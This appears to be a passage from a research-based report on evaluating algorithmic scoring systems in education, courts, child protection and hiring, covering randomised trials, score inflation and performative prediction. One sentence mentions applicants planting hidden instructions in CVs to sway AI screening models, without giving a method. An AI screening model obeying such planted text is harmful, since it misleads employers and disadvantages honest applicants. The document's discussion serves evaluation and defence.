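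San Francisco tried to reduce sorting by making all students wait until ninth grade to take algebra. EdSurge's *Revisiting the Legacy of San Francisco’s Detracking Experiment* (2024) describes a Stanford study that found mixed results and no substantial reduction in disparities in advanced mathematics. Supporters replied that the district had ended tracking without seriously reducing enrolment in advanced calculus. *A New Approach to Algebra in 8th Grade* (Schwartz, 2026) reports more recent research in the city, which suggests that eighth-graders can succeed in algebra if they get extra support.

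Other places keep the advanced courses but change how pupils get into them. Under automatic enrolment, a pupil with a high enough score goes into the advanced course without a teacher's nomination, unless she opts out. An accurate score can then help by identifying able pupils whom teachers overlook. *Closing the Gaps* (Vargas Castaño, Antoine and Miller, 2025) compared Dallas, which adopted such a policy, with a weighted mix of other districts and found that the policy raised the share of pupils taking Algebra I before high school by 11.7 percentage points. FutureEd's *Dallas Policy for Advanced Courses Increases Algebra I Enrollment Before High School* notes that the increase was larger among Hispanic pupils than among Black pupils.

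Enrolling pupils in advanced courses does not guarantee that they benefit. *Examining Effects of Advanced Course Automatic Enrollment Policies and Automatic Notification Tools*, by the research organisation AIR, found that automatic enrolment in Washington State put more pupils in advanced courses without lowering average grades or graduation rates. It had no significant effect on whether pupils went to college or stayed there for a second year. AIR suggests that eleventh and twelfth grade may be too late to change pupils' plans. It also ran a trial in 110 schools of a tool that notified families and counsellors when a pupil was ready for advanced work, but did not enrol the pupil. Overall, the tool did not increase the number of pupils taking advanced courses in tenth grade, though it made pupils 22 to 24 percentage points more likely to plan one for eleventh grade.

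### Why the results conflict

The main studies gave pupils different things and compared them in different ways.

| | When sorting began | What differed between the options | Who was compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | First grade, for 18 months | Classmates and probably the level of lessons, with equal teachers on average | Whole schools with and without tracking |
| Card and Giuliano | Fourth grade, with a new ranking for fifth | Classmates and flexibility of pace, with the same curriculum | Pupils near the cut-off, and year groups with and without a separate class |
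| Hanushek and Wößmann | From age 10 in some countries | Entire schools | National systems |
| Dee and Huffaker | Ninth grade | Course, classmates and support for teachers | Pupils assigned at random to mixed or existing classes |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the low tracks received. In Kenya, the low track had teachers as good as the high track's, whereas the American low tracks described by the National Research Council had the least-qualified teachers. Duflo and her colleagues warn that tracking could hurt weak pupils if the best teachers go to the strongest classes. For each option, an evaluator therefore has to record what is taught, who teaches it, how large the classes are and which later courses it leads to. Without this record, a school that copied the Kenyan sorting rule but gave its low track the newest teachers could wrongly expect the Kenyan result.

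Age and movement between tracks also matter. The National Research Council found that tests are least valid for young children and advised against using large-scale tests for high-stakes decisions about children under eight. A mistake does less harm if the school can soon correct it. The Florida district ranked its pupils again for fifth grade, but a child who enters a lower type of school at 10 may stay there for years. Hanushek and Wößmann suggested that easier movement between tracks might reduce the harm of early tracking, but they had no data on it. An evaluator can count how many pupils move up and down each year and how many of those who move up keep pace with their new class, but she also has to find out why they moved. The National Research Council cites research showing that middle-class parents obtain better placements for their children regardless of test scores, and moves obtained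 this way may correct few of the test's mistakes.

The record also has to include pupils whose placement did not change. When a school moves ten pupils from a remedial class to an algebra class, those already in algebra get new classmates and perhaps slower teaching, and those left in the remedial class lose their strongest classmates. If the ten gain 0.2 standard deviations each but the 20 pupils already in algebra lose 0.1 each, an evaluator who tested only the ten would report a success, even though the average across those 30 pupils did not change.

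## Measuring effects once officials act on the score

Studies of tracking follow pupils whom a school has moved to another class. Many scores have a weaker influence, because a counsellor, judge or caseworker sees the score and then decides what to do. A model that passed every earlier test may therefore change nothing when officials use it.

Suppose a dropout warning system correctly flags 1,000 pupils who would otherwise leave school. Counsellors already know about 600 of them and are helping them as well as they can. They act on only 200 of the other 400 warnings, because they distrust some and have no time for the rest. If their help keeps one in ten of these 200 pupils in school, the system prevents 20 of the 1,000 dropouts. It prevents none if the school has nothing useful to offer. It can also do harm if a counsellor trusts the scores so much that she stops looking out for a struggling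 pupil whom the model rates as safe.

### A dropout warning in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. Counsellors used the results mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared the eighth-grade scores of about 215,000 pupils with whether they graduated on time. The scores had an AUC of 0.80. About 97 per cent of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70 per cent of high-risk pupils. But the ranking had a serious flaw, because among pupils with the same 80 per cent graduation rate, White pupils scored around 35 out of 100 and other pupils around 60,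 so White pupils would come first in the queue for help.

To find out whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and below the cut-offs. A high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6. A moderate label instead of a low one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval that also included zero. The dataset was large, but the comparisons could use only the 1,888 pupils close to one cut-off and the 2,746 close to the other.

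Schools may have done little with the warnings. About a third of districts did not regularly log in to see them. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it did not prescribe what to do for them or systematically record what schools did. Nobody can therefore tell whether the help failed or the pupils never got any. The comparison may also have missed a real effect, because the department told schools on its *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page that they could set their own thresholds. A school that did so would have treated pupils on both sides of the state's cut-off alike.

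The department withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, telling districts that it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*, 92 per cent of pupils graduated on time in 2024–25, the highest rate since the state adopted its current measure in 2009–10. This is poor evidence that the scores were useless, because every district lost them on the same day and graduation may have risen for other reasons. If the department had first withdrawn them from some districts chosen at random, it could have compared those districts with the rest.

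### Admissions readers and a bail judge

In other cases, officials look at a score and decide much as they would have without it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this on 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models to predict admission from the same kinds of information, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. Both had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.88 in tests, but the two models put 73 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The admissions officers saw a score from one of the models, chosen at random.

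When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the results rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so an effect of that size would still increase an applicant's chances by a quarter. Most of the disagreements were also small, so the officers may have relied on the scores but disregarded a difference of one or two tenths, or they may have ignored the scores entirely. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because every application came with a score.

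In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decided at first hearings whether to release arrested people on a signed promise or require cash bail. In randomly chosen cases, the judge also saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, the pre-trial score whose thresholds lead some courts to detain too many people. The judge decided the other cases without it. According to Lee and colleagues, an early analysis by Kosuke Imai and others found that the recommendation had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how the arrested people later behaved.

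Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the trial's interim data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* to find out whether the decisions became more accurate. Selective labels make this hard to measure, since nobody knows how a person given cash bail would have behaved if released on a promise. Randomisation gets around this problem, as invented figures for 1,000 cases in each group show.

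| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a promise, no trouble | 640 | 650 |
| Released on a promise, then missed court or offended | 100 | 90 |
| Cash bail | 260 | 260 |

The judge with the score made 10 fewer mistaken releases. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would cause no trouble if released. That number is unknown, but the judge with the score released 10 more of them, so she must have wrongly required bail from 10 fewer. In total, she made 20 fewer mistakes.

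In the real trial, showing the judge the recommendation did not change the rate of mistakes. Her decisions matched the recommendation in 70 per cent of the 943 cases where she could not see it and 76 per cent of the 948 where she could. The share of people given cash bail stayed at about a quarter. Following the recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because more people would have faced cash bail needlessly. These error rates give equal weight to a needless bail order and a release that ends in a crime, which many people would dispute. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a later randomised trial in Utah to assess and improve the same instrument.

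Officials can also respond to a score without producing the intended benefit. Lee and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Virginia by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in which judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But the judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. Public safety did not improve as the designers had expected. Officials may also trust a system too much. In an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, people overseeing automated recommendations were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate.

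### A child-protection score that helped

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial that ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. About 170 workers took part, compared with one judge in the Dane County trial. The workers decided in teams of about five which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random half of families, they could see a risk score like Allegheny County's. The score had an AUC of 0.76 for predicting a child's removal from home. The teams recorded looking at it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could.

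The trial followed 4,681 children through statewide hospital records. Injury-related admissions fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though this result alone could be due to chance. An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just large enough to be unlikely by chance. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not the way to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, though some were weaker. The evidence of a benefit is therefore good but not overwhelming, and it comes from one county.

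The teams achieved this by choosing better which reports to investigate, not by following the score. They investigated about 30 per cent of reports whether or not they had the score, and having it did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. But investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the teams had the score, compared with 6 per cent when they did not, and the children whom the teams decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards. Teams with the score also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes somewhat more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score gave workers a quick summary of a family's history, which left them more time to think about the new allegation. An evaluator who measured only whether workers followed the score would have concluded that it had no effect.

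### Job interviews led by AI

In the next trial, the AI gathered information but did not score anyone. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The trial randomly assigned one group of applicants to a human interviewer and another to an AI interviewer, and let a third group choose between them. Recruiters saw the interview and the result of a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer.

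According to Zhao and Wei, the main comparison covered 53,660 applications. Job offers rose by 12 per cent, from 8.70 per cent of applications with a human interviewer to 9.73 per cent with the AI, or about 10 more per 1,000. The number of people who started work rose by 18 per cent, and the number still employed after a month rose by 17 per cent. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Given the choice, 78 per cent of applicants preferred the AI. Of those assigned to it, 5 per cent ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and 7 per cent had technical problems.

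In the 2026 revision of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to the AI's consistency. It kept to the interview plan more reliably than many different recruiters did, while still responding to each applicant. But the recruiters knew who had led each interview, and in the human group they judged interviews they had conducted themselves, which may explain some of the extra offers. A month is also a short time to keep a job. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI interviews, which reduces the saving. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with the recruitment firm.

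*Better Together* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) measured both prediction and results at another recruitment platform. Adding ratings from an AI interview raised a model's AUC by 0.18 for junior candidates and 0.08 for others. Candidates whom recruiters shortlisted with the help of the AI interviews were also more likely to pass a final interview, conducted by people who did not know how anyone had been shortlisted. The estimated gain was 17.5 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in the other, with margins of error of about 17 and 23 points. Applicants bore part of the burden of giving the employer better information, and 75 per cent of those invited never completed the AI interview.

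| System | How well it predicted | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin dropout warning | AUC 0.80 for graduating on time | High-risk label: 4.8 points more graduation, possibly chance |
| University admissions scores | AUC 0.81 to 0.88 for admission | Higher score shown: 0.4 points more admission, possibly chance |
| Dane County pre-trial score | More mistakes than the judge if followed automatically | No change in the judge's rate of mistakes |
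| Colorado child-protection score | AUC 0.76 for removal from home | Harm index 0.05 standard deviations lower |
| AI-led job interviews | Made no prediction | 12 per cent more offers, 17 per cent more people employed after a month |

The AUCs refer to different outcomes, so they can't be used to rank the models. But among these systems, a higher AUC did not come with a larger benefit.

### Designing a study of a system in use

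An evaluator first has to decide what to randomise. Assigning individual cases requires the fewest people, but the same officials handle cases with and without the score and may apply what they learn from one group to the other, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. In the Colorado child-protection trial, siblings shared an assignment because one decision covered the whole household, and a family kept its assignment if it was reported again. In another child-protection trial, Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues assigned the score by team and day, so a family could change groups with each new report.

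Randomising officials limits this mixing, but few agencies have enough of them, and Dane County's trial had only one judge. Randomising whole sites also captures the effects of training and shared habits. A 2014 trial of early warning systems randomised 73 American schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on the other outcomes, but *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the systems also reduced course failure.

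Site trials have to be large because pupils at the same school tend to have similar results. Suppose a state wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in graduation among flagged pupils from 70 to 75 per cent. If it assigns pupils individually, it needs about 2,500. If it assigns schools, it has to multiply that number by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of flagged pupils per school and ρ measures how alike pupils at the same school are, from 0 to 1. With 50 flagged pupils per school and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so the state needs about 8,600 pupils in more than 170 schools. Partial use raises the number further. If counsellors act on only half of the warnings, the average effect falls from 5 points to 2.5, and even a trial that assigns pupils individually needs about 10,000.

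The main outcome should come from records that the officials do not create, which is why Grimon and Mills used hospital records. They started counting 30 days after the first report, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. The evaluator should also record whether the official saw the score, what she decided and what help the person received. With such records, Wisconsin could have learned at which step its system failed.

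A longer study measures a system's effects more completely, but its results describe an older version of the system. A pupil scored in eighth grade graduates at least four years later, by which time the state has retrained its model several times. Attendance and course grades are available sooner, but better attendance may not lead to more graduations. A study can report these early results and keep following the pupils.

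Sometimes it would be wrong to withhold a system, for example when good evidence already shows that it prevents serious harm. If the agency cannot introduce the system everywhere at once, it can choose at random which offices get it first. The agency can also give everyone the system and randomise who gets an addition, such as an extra counsellor. Lee and colleagues compared two models that they considered equally defensible, so that no applicant received a score from a model known to be worse. They acknowledge that some applicants still got a less favourable score than the other model would have given them.

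In other cases it would be wrong, or illegal, to decide by score alone. Colorado requires investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history, so Grimon and Mills could not test decisions made that way. Instead, they used families whose scores the workers had not seen to estimate the best result the score could achieve on its own. Where the score would have led to the same decision the workers made, the outcome was known. Where only the workers had investigated, Grimon and Mills assumed that not investigating would have done no harm, which favours the score. Where only the score would have led to an investigation, they tried a range of possible benefits. Under realistic assumptions, workers who could see the score did at least as well as this best case, though the difference could be due to chance. An agency can make a similar comparison before introducing a system by calculating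 scores without showing them to anyone.

### Better prediction or more help

An agency that finds little effect may want to buy a more accurate model, but it could also spend the money on more places or better help. Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils, 100 of whom will drop out, and can tutor 50. Each change in the table costs the same.

| | Pupils tutored | Future dropouts among them | Share of these kept in school | Pupils kept in school |
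|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 50 | 25 | 1 in 5 | 5 |
| More accurate model | 50 | 30 | 1 in 5 | 6 |
| Twice as many places | 100 | 45 | 1 in 5 | 9 |
| Better tutoring | 50 | 25 | 2 in 5 | 10 |

The more accurate model is the worst of the three purchases. The present model is still worth having, because assigning the 50 places by lottery would keep only about one pupil in school.

Juan Perdomo's *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) analyses this choice mathematically, using the prediction-access ratio:

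gain from slightly more places ÷ gain from slightly better prediction.

An agency should pay for more places if the ratio is greater than the cost of the places divided by the cost of the better prediction. In the example, doubling the places keeps 4 more pupils in school and the better model keeps 1, a ratio of 4, so the places are the better purchase unless they cost more than four times as much as the better model. Perdomo found that if a model explains even a small part of the variation in outcomes and places are very scarce, adding places does far more good than improving the model. This result applies while some people who would benefit from a place still don't have one. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) extends the ratio to programmes that try to find the people in greatest need, such as those with the lowest incomes. It measures success by how many of these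 people a programme identifies, so an agency still has to find out whether its help works.

In Wisconsin, even the existing predictions may have been more detailed than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues built one model using only information about schools and districts, and another that added information about each pupil. Among the 11 per cent of pupils each model rated most at risk, 68 per cent graduated on time with the simpler model and 61 per cent with the more detailed one. If help raises every such pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points, using either model leads to 50 more on-time graduates per 1,000 pupils helped. Officials could also use the simpler model to direct money to whole schools, for smaller classes or better buildings, and five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the simpler model offered a more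 practical way to raise graduation rates.

The two models are equally useful only if the help works equally well for all these pupils. If the help keeps in school one in eight of those who would not have graduated on time, the detailed model leads to about 49 extra graduates per 1,000 and the simpler one to 40. The simpler model also overlooks struggling pupils at good schools, but the pupils it selects have better attendance and test scores, so they may respond better to help. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

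More places are not always available, and Colorado's teams investigated no more families with the score than without it. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. Grimon and Mills estimate that it spared about 20 children serious harm and saved the public at least $62,500 per child, or $1.25 million in total. Many of these children may already have suffered maltreatment, so the true saving could be much smaller, but even a quarter of the estimated saving would cover the tool's cost.

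## How high stakes change behaviour and the score itself

The Colorado child-protection trial lasted about 16 months. When an agency uses a score for longer, people have time to learn what raises or lowers it, and some change their behaviour. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor. For example, when one employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

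Most of the evidence comes from schools. Many American states have attached consequences to test scores since the 1970s, and researchers have followed some of the pupils into adult life.

### How scores rise faster than learning

A test covers only a sample of what pupils are supposed to learn. Suppose a mathematics curriculum has ten equally important topics, and the test nearly always covers the same four. At first, pupils can answer half the questions on any topic. Teachers then spend more time on the four tested topics, where pupils reach 80 per cent, and less on the other six, where they fall to 40 per cent. The test score rises by 30 points. But across the whole curriculum, pupils can answer (4 × 80 + 6 × 40) ÷ 10, or 56 per cent of questions, a gain of 6 points. The other 24 points are score inflation, a rise in scores without a matching rise in what the test is meant to measure.

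From the start, the test covered too little of what it was meant to measure, but this did little harm while teachers treated all ten topics alike. Evidence that a test is valid when the stakes are low may therefore not hold when they are high. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a chapter in the new edition of *Educational Measurement*, Ho and Polikoff (2025) want testers to plan for high-stakes uses from the beginning, rather than validate a score first and leave its use in accountability for someone else to examine later.

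Some test preparation is legitimate. The National Research Council approved of teaching all the objectives of a test that represents the full curriculum, and of making sure that pupils know its format. If a pupil loses marks on a mathematics test because she has never seen a multiple-choice answer sheet, her score understates her ability in mathematics. The Council objected to teaching so narrowly to one test that scores rise without an improvement in broader skills.

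Researchers measure score inflation by comparing results on the high-stakes test with results on a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared for. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports such a comparison in a large, poor urban district that had changed its official test after 1986. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The results below are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is typical of American pupils in the seventh month of third grade, which is about when these pupils took the tests.

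| Year | Mathematics test | Median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, then the official one | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New official test | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New official test | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

The district's official scores were poor when the new test was introduced but later recovered. But pupils were about four months behind those of 1986 on the old test, which teachers had stopped preparing for. After the researchers adjusted for the age of the old test's norms, the median school scored about six months lower on the old test than on the new one.

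Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a different version of the new test a few weeks after the official one. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 78th percentile on both, so low effort probably doesn't explain the gap, although extra practice could have hidden some loss of effort. In reading, however, the median school did about equally well on the old and new tests in 1990, so an evaluator can't assume that inflation in one subject extends to another.

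In a discussion of Texas, Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects to comparisons of this kind. Pupils should be expected to improve faster on a test that matches their state's curriculum than on a general national one. If a state decides to teach more algebra and less geometry, a national test with a lot of geometry will understate its success. The evaluator must therefore decide which topics belong to the construct before choosing the second test. Koretz and colleagues partly met this objection with their own test, which matched the content of the official test and the district's curriculum but used different types of question. They gave both tests in two other districts to allow for their test's harder questions. Pupils still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics on the researchers' test.

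A more recent national study, *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), compares results on states' own tests with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils and has no direct consequences for them or their teachers. Between 2009 and 2024, state test results improved by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP results in each two-year period. If a state kept the same test for ten years, a gap of that size would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation. The comparison does not separate score inflation from real differences in what the tests cover. NAEP's two-year changes are also imprecise for a single state, so a gap in one state over one period may be chance.

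In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found that Kentucky teachers attributed the first rise in scores under a new state test much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge.

### What school accountability did to pupils

Pupils can learn more even while their scores are inflated. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, required every state to test pupils each year and to impose sanctions on schools that kept missing their targets. Some states already had similar systems, so the law changed less for them. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) used these states as a comparison group and examined how far each group's NAEP results departed from earlier trends. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics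 scores by about 0.22 standard deviations. Low-scoring eighth-graders also improved in mathematics, but there was no consistent gain in fourth-grade reading. Because NAEP carried no stakes for schools, teaching to the state tests is unlikely to explain the gains.

Brian Jacob's earlier study of Chicago, which Dee and Jacob summarise, found both real and doubtful gains. Scores on the city's high-stakes tests rose after it introduced accountability, but younger pupils made no similar gains on a low-stakes state test. Teachers also placed more children in special education.

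Reviewing this research, Ho and Polikoff conclude that school accountability often raises average attainment, especially in mathematics and the early grades, but does little to close gaps between groups. A 2011 National Research Council review was less positive, describing the effects as small and in several programmes close to zero. Ho and Polikoff draw on newer studies and don't regard 0.2 standard deviations as small. They also report that schools moved teaching time from untested subjects to tested ones. Some teachers concentrated on pupils just below the pass mark, though other studies did not find this. In Chicago, researchers used suspicious patterns of answers to estimate that about 5 per cent of teachers had cheated.

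Higher scores matter most if they lead to something pupils will value later. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016), in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, followed pupils who entered Texas high schools in the 1990s. Texas rated schools by the share of tenth-graders who passed exams in reading, writing and mathematics. To avoid the lowest rating, a school needed a pass rate of 25 per cent in 1995, rising by five points a year to 50 per cent in 2000. A school could therefore be safe one year and at risk the next without any change in its pupils. Deming and colleagues compared year groups at risk of a particular rating with others at the same school that were not. The table shows the effects on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam.

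| Outcome | School at risk of the lowest rating | School close to a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade mathematics on time | 4.7 points higher | No clear change |
| Attended a four-year college | 1.9 points higher | 1.8 points lower |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | 1.3 points higher | 0.7 points lower |
| Yearly earnings at 25 | $298 higher | $748 lower |

Schools trying to avoid the lowest rating seem to have taught these pupils more. Those trying for a high rating seem to have classified more low scorers as needing special education, which exempted them from the exams. Deming and colleagues have strong but indirect evidence for this explanation. The average effect of pressure to earn a high rating was too small to distinguish from chance, so an evaluator who looked only at averages would have missed the harm. All these schools were under the same system, so the study does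 not measure the overall effect of accountability in Texas.

Results are worse when the consequences fall on pupils themselves. Some states have required pupils to pass an exit exam to graduate. According to Ho and Polikoff, these exams have not raised attainment or appreciably affected employment and pay. They have modestly reduced graduation, mainly among Black pupils and the lowest scorers. The large losses that opponents feared did not occur, and overall graduation rates kept rising for other reasons.

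Retention, which means making a pupil repeat a year, has more mixed results. In 2018–19, 17 states and the District of Columbia used a third-grade reading test to decide who moved up. Pupils who repeat a year often score higher afterwards, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison. In fourth grade they are a year older than their new classmates, so comparing them with others in the same grade favours retention, while children of the same age have been taught different material. The gains may also fade. Long-term effects on finishing high school are close to zero or slightly negative, and retention in later grades appears to do more harm. Some studies also found more misbehaviour or adult crime among pupils who were held back.

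Many retention policies include summer school or extra reading lessons, so researchers have trouble separating the effect of repeating the year from the effect of the help. Ho and Polikoff think anyone who runs or proposes such a policy should have to show that it helps failing pupils more than promoting them would. This is reasonable, since a school could usually offer the lessons without making the child repeat a year.

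### When applicants adapt to a screening model

A hiring model's scores can lose their meaning in much the same way as school test scores. Suppose 100 people who apply to an insurance company mention experience with a certain claims system, and 80 of them have really used it. The model learns to treat mentioning the system as a good sign. Applicants find out, and the next year 300 of them mention it, of whom 120 have used it. The share with real experience has fallen from 80 to 40 per cent, but if the company tests the model only on old CVs, mentioning the system will still look like a good sign.

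The model-written CVs in Xu, Li and Jiang's 2025 simulation and the hidden instructions in Zhao and Wei's 2026 review suggest that this kind of tailoring can help applicants. These results measure what an applicant could gain, not how many applicants use such methods or whether employers hire worse people as a result.

An employer can use Koretz's method to find out, by giving the same kind of work-sample test to a random group of applicants each year and comparing the results with their CV scores. If CV scores rise by half a standard deviation and work-sample results stay the same, applicants have learned to write for the model. If both rise, the company may be attracting better people, or applicants may have taken courses in the skills it wants. As with school tests, some preparation is harmless. An applicant who rehearses with a chatbot before an AI-led interview may only be getting over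 her nerves, but if she memorises answers she doesn't understand, the interview will overstate what she knows.

The comparison with school tests fails when people don't know a system is scoring them. A patient who has never heard of her hospital's risk score can't adjust her behaviour to it. Even people who know about a score may be unable to change its inputs, such as grades from years ago. Secrecy can protect a score from gaming, but it also prevents people from correcting mistakes in their records.

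Officials may still respond to a score that the people being sorted have never seen. In Texas, schools changed which pupils counted. Incentives can also favour low scores. Nevada gives districts extra money for pupils with low GRAD scores, so a district might lose funding by improving those pupils' attendance. Researchers have not observed this effect there, but the possibility is a reason to check how districts record attendance.

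Schools can also respond to pressure better than most job applicants can. Teachers can teach more mathematics, and NAEP results suggest that in some places they did. An applicant who rewrites her CV the night before a deadline gains no new skills. A sorting system that relies mostly on self-descriptions is therefore likely to produce more score inflation and less improvement than a broad school test.

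### Predictions that change what they predict

Gaming changes the information that goes into a score. A prediction can also change the outcome, even if nobody games it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes performative prediction as a shift in the data in response to the use of a predictive model. The prediction may be self-defeating, as when an app recommends the fastest road to so many drivers that the road becomes congested. It may also be self-fulfilling, as when a bank fails because customers hear that it will fail and withdraw their money.

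A model's expected error, as usually defined, assumes a fixed population. If using a model f changes how people turn out, the relevant population is the one that exists after its introduction. Call this D(f). The error that matters is then

E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with X and Y drawn from D(f).

As before, ℓ is the size of each mistake, X is a person's record and Y is the outcome. A held-out test on old records estimates the error under D(old), the population before anyone used the model. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies the case in which a prediction about a person directly affects her outcome but doesn't change her record.

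Developers can try to make a model accurate for the population as it will be after the model is used, but this does not make the model good for people. Suppose a school supports a pupil only if the model predicts that she is likely to pass. Her chance of passing is 80 per cent with support and 20 per cent without it. Predictions of 80 and 20 per cent would both be accurate, because the first gets her support and the second denies it. A developer who tests only for accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer the prediction that helps her.

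Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that it is always possible to predict social events accurately and efficiently, by his standard of accuracy, regardless of how the predictions influence the data. He also showed that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

The same problem arises in medicine when doctors use predictions to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can harm a group of patients and still predict well after doctors start using it, because the patients' worse outcomes match its predictions.

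A school could make this mistake with a model that predicts who will benefit from extra support. The model predicts that 200 of 1,000 pupils will gain little, so the school withdraws their support and changes nothing for the other 800.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passes among the 200 | 100 (50%) | 40 (20%) |
| Passes among the other 800 | 640 (80%) | 640 (80%) |
| All passes | 740 | 680 |
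| Gap in pass rates | 30 points | 60 points |
| Accuracy, if the school treats the 200 as predicted failures | 74% | 80% |

Sixty more pupils fail. Yet the gap between the two groups has doubled, so a school that uses the gap to check the model will think the model has improved. If the school retrains a model on the new results to predict who will pass, that model will give pupils like these only a 20 per cent chance. But if nothing else changed, support had been raising their pass rate by 30 points, which contradicts the prediction that they would gain little.

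The school could have discovered this by keeping support for a random 50 of the 200. About 25 of the 50 (50 per cent) would have passed, compared with 30 of the 150 without support (20 per cent). The 95 per cent margin of error on that 30-point difference is about 15 points, so even this small trial would have been enough to detect the harm.

A model that had correctly given these pupils a 50 per cent chance of passing before the change would now be badly calibrated, because only 20 per cent pass. This would be a warning that the decision had hurt people, though developers usually treat worse calibration as a fault to fix by retraining. Calibration can also worsen when a decision helps people, as when a dropout warning becomes less accurate because the help worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, their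 decisions have not changed the average result for patients with any given score, so the model has been no use for those decisions.

### Signs to monitor after launch

How much monitoring a system needs depends on what it could change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) offers a matrix that rates a model on how strongly it can change its surroundings and how serious those changes would be. A model that withdraws support from pupils would rank high on both. One that sets the order in which staff read applications would rank lower, if they read them all with equal care.

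| Sign | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Scores rise but the underlying quality does not | Each year, give a random sample a second test or work sample that has no consequences, and compare the two trends |
| The same score comes to mean less | Among people with similar scores, track how many do well on the second measure |
| People gather just above the cut-off | Count the scores in narrow bands on either side and compare them with the counts before launch |
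| Fewer people count toward the results | Track exemptions, special-education referrals, dropouts and missing records |
| Staff neglect work that nobody scores | Log teaching time or staff time, and test some of the neglected subjects or tasks |
| Help moves to people near a threshold | Record who gets help at each score, and check the results of those far below the threshold |
| A prediction brings about its own outcome | Keep the usual support for a random part of the group that would lose it, and compare results |

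An evaluator needs a baseline for each sign from before the launch. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation. For example, special-education referrals may rise because a school has started to notice children it used to overlook. The evaluator can check this by looking at a sample of the new cases.

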